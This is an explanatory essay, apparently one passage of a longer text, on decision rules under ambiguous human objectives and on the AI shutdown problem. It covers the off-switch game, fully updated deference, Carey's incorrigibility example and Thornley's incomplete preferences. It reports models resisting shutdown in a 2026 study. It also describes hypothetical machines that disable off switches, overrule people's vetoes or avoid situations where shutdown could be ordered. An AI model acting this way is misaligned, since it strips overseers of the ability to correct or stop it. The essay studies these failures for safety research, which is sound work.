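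Manski argues that the first step is unnecessary, because the identified set can serve as the list of possible truths that decision theory needs. The decision maker adds the available options and a measure of how good each would be under each possible truth. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* likewise notes that a decision maker can use maximin, minimax regret or expected welfare to choose an action without estimating the true state.

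Manski contrasts this with the way medicine often uses clinical trials. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim that a new treatment and the old one are equally good, and typically a 10–20% chance of missing a real difference. If the test doesn't reject the claim, doctors keep the old treatment. He sees no reason why someone who cares about patients should accept those particular error rates, or ignore how much patients lose from each kind of error.

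Manski also applies the argument to climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, and records of the past climate don't show which model is best. Modellers usually average the forecasts into one projection, partly because they think policymakers need a single number. Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead kept a range of models and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

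Sometimes the decision maker can divide people between options instead of choosing one for everyone. Suppose an established treatment saves 50% of patients, and a new one saves somewhere between 30% and 80%. Under maximin, everyone gets the old treatment. Under minimax regret, 60% of patients get the new one. If the new treatment saves 80%, the other 40% each have a 30-point lower chance of survival than they could have had, an average loss of 12 points across all patients. If it saves only 30%, the 60% who received it each lose 20 points, again an average loss of 12. Any other division would do worse in one of the two cases.

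A helper serving one person can do something similar over time, for example by giving Nadia cake on five nights and fruit on five others. It can't do this with a one-time choice, such as surgery for a single patient.

The approach depends on the list of possible truths being complete. Manski acknowledges that decision theory doesn't deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of. If Tomas actually goes to the clinic to see a friend who works there, none of these rules protects a helper that considers only rewards A and B.

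### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Maximin compares options only by their worst results. If the flat were worth a million under A instead of 10, someone using maximin would still buy the coat to avoid a possible loss of 1. The economist John Harsanyi made this complaint in 1975 about the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin. He imagined someone offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York however unlikely a crash is.

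Minimax regret avoids some of this excess because it counts missed benefits as well as losses. Its weakness is that adding an option can change the choice even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the helper could also do something worth −5 under A and 12 under B. This raises the best result under B to 12, so the flat's largest regret rises from 3 to 13 and the coat's from 9 to 10. The new option's largest regret is 15. The choice therefore switches from the flat to the coat, although neither has changed in value.

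The objection that worst-case rules are too cautious is strongest when the set of possible rewards is wide. If an observer assumes nothing about Nadia's mistakes, every dessert is the worst possible choice under some reward that fits her behaviour, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. Excluding the strangest rewards makes these rules less cautious, but the helper's safety then depends on that exclusion, which is a normative assumption. Using a limited set of priors, such as 0.2 to 0.6 for Tomas, is a similar compromise.

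The charge is weaker when a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse. Maximizing expected utility can also lead to caution in such cases if the helper gives the bad outcome enough weight. But when the reward is unidentified, no evidence determines that weight, and a helper that sets it too low will take the risk with complete confidence. Harsanyi's traveller could look up how often planes crash, but the helper has no such record for Tomas's hidden wants.

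A default such as doing nothing can be too cautious. It works well for gifts, since Tomas loses nothing if he gets neither a flat nor a coat. But a patient who is getting steadily worse may die if the default is to do nothing. Someone has to decide what the default is, and for a machine it could be to wait for instructions or to let a person switch it off.

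## Does lasting uncertainty about human objectives keep a machine open to correction?

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction only if their response depends on what they want, so uncertainty that no response can reduce gives it no such reason. If the machine represents that uncertainty with a single probability, it may override people. If it keeps a range of probabilities, its behaviour depends on the rule it follows when it can't tell whether acting or stopping is better.

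### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a machine that can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's only aim is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose Tomas's helper can sign a long lease for him on the flat above the clinic. The lease is worth 10 to him if he likes being at the clinic (reward A) and −6 if he likes the journey there (reward B). The helper gives each reward a probability of 0.5, so signing at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. If the helper asks first, and Tomas stops it only under B, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

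Write U for the value of the action. When the person always decides correctly, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is the smaller of these two numbers:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]  and  P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

For the lease, the two numbers are 5 and 3, so the gain is 3. Neither number can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

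Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, concludes that a machine unsure of our objectives has a reason to let us switch it off. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book in which a digital assistant could book an expensive hotel. The booking's value to the assistant's owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. On average, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18.

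The helper doesn't need to know how much the lease matters to Tomas under each reward. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that preferences alone can't reveal such amounts. But whatever the amounts, asking someone who never errs is as good as signing under A and better under B. Multiplying every value under B by ten reversed the choice between the flat and the coat, but it makes no difference here.

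### When the answer would be the same either way

Nadia eats cake every night, and her helper could cancel the cake and order fruit instead. Under reward A, she would enjoy fruit more and eats cake out of habit, so the change is worth 10. Under reward B, she prefers cake, and the change is worth −6. If each reward has a probability of 0.5, the change has an expected value of 2, as the lease did.

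If the helper asks, Nadia says no under both rewards, because the habit that makes her take cake also makes her refuse fruit. Asking is therefore worth 0, and by its own calculation the helper does better to cancel the cake without asking. If she would say yes under both rewards, asking would be worth 2, the same as acting. If she tossed a coin, asking would be worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalize this by replacing the person with a random process unrelated to the action's value. Waiting is then never worth more than the better of acting and switching off.

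Rewards A and B both fit everything Tomas did while the clinic door was open, but they predict different answers about the lease, so asking him about it tells the helper as much as blocking the door. With Nadia, the helper doesn't know how her wants lead to her answers, so her answer tells it nothing. This kind of uncertainty lasts longest, and it therefore gives a machine the least reason to listen to people.

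The helper could assume that Nadia probably says what she wants. Her refusal would then count as evidence, and asking could be the best option again. But that is a normative assumption, and nothing she says could confirm it.

### People who sometimes answer wrongly

Suppose Tomas gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever reward is true. Asking is then worth 5 − 8e, which falls below 2 when e is above 37.5%. The helper tolerates far fewer errors if it is more confident that the lease is a good idea.

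| Probability of A | Value of signing at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which signing at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off for a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The gain from waiting is

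s² × (how strongly the person's answer responds to U) − |m| × (the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

More uncertainty raises the first term, and an erratic person lowers it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't wait. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Neth thinks the trade-off undermines Russell's conclusion. Suppose the hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90, and the assistant is 90% sure its owner would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant should book without asking. Neth sees no reason to expect a lower rate, because people mishear questions, lie and deceive themselves.

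The comparison with free information also fails here, because an assistant that defers must act on the owner's answer. The theorem gives a machine a reason to listen to people, but not to obey them. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant would lose nothing by hearing the owner's answer if it could still book the hotel after a no, but deferring rules that out.

One reply is that the assistant is right to book, since from its point of view a "no" is probably a mistake. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the assistant started with sensible probabilities. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the correct objective. If answers can be misleading, they have to write down a good prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth gives the example of a machine confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently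 orange. It might carry out the plan without asking, and nobody could undo the result.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, are more comfortable with disobedience. They proved that a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and acts on that estimate does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. The best robot obeys every order if and only if the person never errs. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is desirable.

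All of this assumes the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend giving robots a model that is too rich rather than too simple, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

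Some apparent errors come from the way people are asked to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who must choose between options she can't compare, as Ana couldn't compare her two job offers. She may choose differently on different days, and a machine that expects a complete ranking will treat the variation as error and become less willing to defer. This problem goes away if she can answer that the options are incomparable.

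In a simulation, 1,000 machines each learned from 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept only their single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

### What happens once the machine has learned

*Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a different objection, raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. If people's behaviour shows what they want, a machine can do better by learning from it than by letting them decide. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, because shutdown would prevent it from acting on what it will learn.

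If Tomas answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking him about the lease is worth 4.2. Suppose the helper instead disables its off switch, watches what he does on ten mornings when the clinic door is blocked, and then decides for itself. It would almost certainly learn which reward is true, so this plan is worth nearly 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem at the end of their paper, noting that the person's use of the off switch is the only source of information in their game.

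Designers might try to keep the machine permanently uncertain by giving it a question that no observation can answer. Yudkowsky replies that the machine would then average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed objective. Nadia's helper does this when it averages 10 and −6 to get 2. No evidence will shift its probability of 0.5, but it will cancel the cake as readily as if it knew the change was worth exactly 2. Like the helper that chose the season ticket for Tomas, it would also have a reason to stop anyone from resetting that probability.

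A machine may also find a compromise that scores better, on average across the objectives it considers possible, than anything people would choose. If it thinks people are equally likely to want a universe full of paperclips or one full of staples, filling half with each is probably such a compromise. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is unsure only which colour of paperclip people like best. That AI could accept correction about the colour and still have no reason to accept correction about making paperclips at all.

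The objection matters because a machine may learn a wrong objective and stop deferring. If learning always led to the right one, the loss of deference would be harmless, and Yudkowsky agrees that nobody would then need to correct the machine. But if the reward is only partially identified, a machine that has learned all it can from the evidence can still act on a prior that its designers chose, perhaps without realizing they had.

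*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error causes the failure. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) One route is always worth 1 to a person. Another is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the machine's reward function has the wrong sign and scores the −50 as 54. The machine therefore takes the harmful route in 5% of all cases, whatever the person orders. The average loss from this is 2.5, and no strategy the person adopts can make up for it.

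Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. Carey then built in compliance, so that the machine always shuts down when told to. The person can then send the machine along the safe route and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a path that avoids situations where it would have to shut down, the loss returns. Carey also tried giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but it then shut down even when working properly. Making shutdown exactly as valuable to the machine as continuing was fragile, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch brought the problem back.

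Carey's machine has ruled out the true reward, and no evidence can bring it back. Strong assumptions about people can also rule out the true reward. An economist who assumes that staying put has a reward of 0 gets a single reward for Tomas, and a helper that accepted this assumption would have nothing left to ask him about. If the assumption is wrong, the helper loses both the correct answer and its reason to accept correction. Carey concludes that it is safer to rely on one small, verified shutdown mechanism than on a whole prior being free of errors.

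### How long could deference last in practice?

Deference might last much longer in practice than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Learning about the lease doesn't tell a helper what Tomas wants in every new situation, and the same-day trip by car showed that a new option can make a settled question matter again. As long as the machine can learn something about each new plan from people's answers, it has a new reason to ask each time. The argument implies that these reasons run out once there is nothing left to learn, but not how soon that happens.

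People may also know things about the world that a machine doesn't, which would give it a reason to listen to them even if it knew exactly what they wanted. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can also lead a machine to avoid shutdown, even if the person is rational and shares the machine's goals. A machine that has seen something reassuring may expect the person to stop it only because they haven't seen it. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee appropriate shutdown in this framework. Two of them are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.

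Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that resistance is as likely as the usual arguments suggest. A machine might value human preferences alongside its other goals, so a request to stop could change what it prefers to do. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. This is a good reply if the request is informative, or if the machine values compliance for its own sake. It doesn't help with Nadia, because her "no" means the same thing under both rewards.

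Tests on language models don't settle the question, because nobody knows whether these models make decisions in the way the theory describes. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A message telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance by explaining how to comply. Some of the resistance may have come from confusion about what the user wanted, which a clearer instruction could fix.

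### A helper with a range of probabilities

Now suppose Tomas's helper can give reward A any probability p from 0.2 to 0.6. Signing the lease at once is worth 16p − 6, which ranges from −2.8 to 3.6, and switching off is worth 0. If Tomas always answers correctly, asking is worth 10p, which ranges from 2 to 6. Asking is better than signing or switching off for every p in the range, and this holds as long as Tomas answers wrongly less than about 28% of the time.

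Nadia's helper has the same range, with A meaning that she would enjoy fruit more. Asking her is worth 0, since she always says no. Changing her dessert is again worth between −2.8 and 3.6, so the helper can't rank it against leaving her alone. If it guards against the worst prior, it leaves her alone. If it minimises its largest regret over the priors, it changes her dessert, because the largest regret is 2.8 if it acts and 3.6 if it doesn't. If it settles on a probability of 0.4, it also changes her dessert, since the change is then worth 0.4.

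Nadia does better if the helper obeys people by default and departs from that only when every prior in the range favours doing so. It then accepts her no, whereas a helper with a single prior of 0.5 would have overruled her. A car following the same rule would not have to obey a toddler who pressed the off switch on a motorway, provided every reward it considered possible made stopping there worse than driving on. Lasting ambiguity can protect a person's veto where a single probability would not, but only if someone has given the machine this default.

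A range of probabilities can also make a machine avoid asking. Neth cites earlier work showing that ambiguity-averse reasoners sometimes refuse free information. Suppose Tomas's helper gives A a probability of exactly 0.5, so that the lease is worth 2, but has no idea how often his answers are right, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. After either answer, the probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1, and a helper that guards against the worst case would then do nothing, which is worth 0. If it foresees this, it signs the lease without asking. Letting the answer decide looks no better to it, because that could be worth as little as −3.

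### Preferences with gaps built in

Elliott Thornley proposes a way to make machines accept shutdown that doesn't rely on uncertainty about objectives. The goal in *The Shutdown Problem* is a machine that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button. Roughly, a machine has a reason to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it could do with the button unpressed, and a reason to cause the pressing if it prefers what it could do with the button pressed.

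A companion paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, proposes removing both reasons. Thornley would train machines to have no preference between any two trajectories (courses of events) of different lengths, where length is the time the machine runs before shutdown. The machines would keep preferences between trajectories of the same length. A machine could then prefer finishing ten errands in an hour to finishing five, and have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. One way to train this is to give the machine less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) develops this method.

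Such a gap must persist no matter how much the machine could achieve by running longer, and no matter what it later learns about people. The machine must also not give up anything to influence the outcome in either direction. The gap in the preferences of Nadia's helper comes from its beliefs, and the next table shows how easily it closes.

| Situation | Value of overruling Nadia, across the range of priors | Can the helper rank it against complying? |
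|---|---|---|
| The original plan (10 under A, −6 under B) | −2.8 to 3.6 | No |
| The plan is slightly better under A (11) | −2.6 to 4.2 | No |
| The plan is much better under A (40) | 3.2 to 21.6 | Yes, it overrules her |
| A new assumption about her mistakes raises the range to 0.5–0.8 | 2 to 6.8 | Yes, it overrules her |
| The helper finds a compromise worth 1 under both rewards | 1 | Yes, it overrules her |

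A belief-based gap therefore doesn't serve Thornley's purpose. It survives small improvements, as a gap should, but closes when the stakes are high enough, when the range moves, or when the machine finds a plan that suits every reward. People are likely to need a working off switch most in those cases. The gap also concerns only one plan, while Thornley needs a gap between every pair of different lengths.

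*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Thornley's gap requires no uncertainty about objectives, so the gap could in principle survive full updating. But it wouldn't help the machine learn which dessert Nadia prefers, and a machine that had learned the wrong reward would still do the wrong things until somebody stopped it.

The proposal has problems of its own. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that machines with gaps in their preferences end up following worse plans than they could have. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against this claim. A machine can avoid such losses by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down, but that rule might interfere with the shutdown button. If the machine passed up a chance to finish ten errands and then shut down, the rule could later stop it from accepting shutdown at the same hour with only five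 finished. Thorstad objects that solutions of this general kind reduce performance too much.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no benefit from continuing, however large, could outweigh it. This avoids the closing gap in the table, because a plan worth 40 under A counts no more against the instruction than one worth 10. The priority would also have to rule out attempts to avoid receiving the instruction. Otherwise a machine could behave like Carey's, which complied with every order to shut down but took a route on which nobody could give one.
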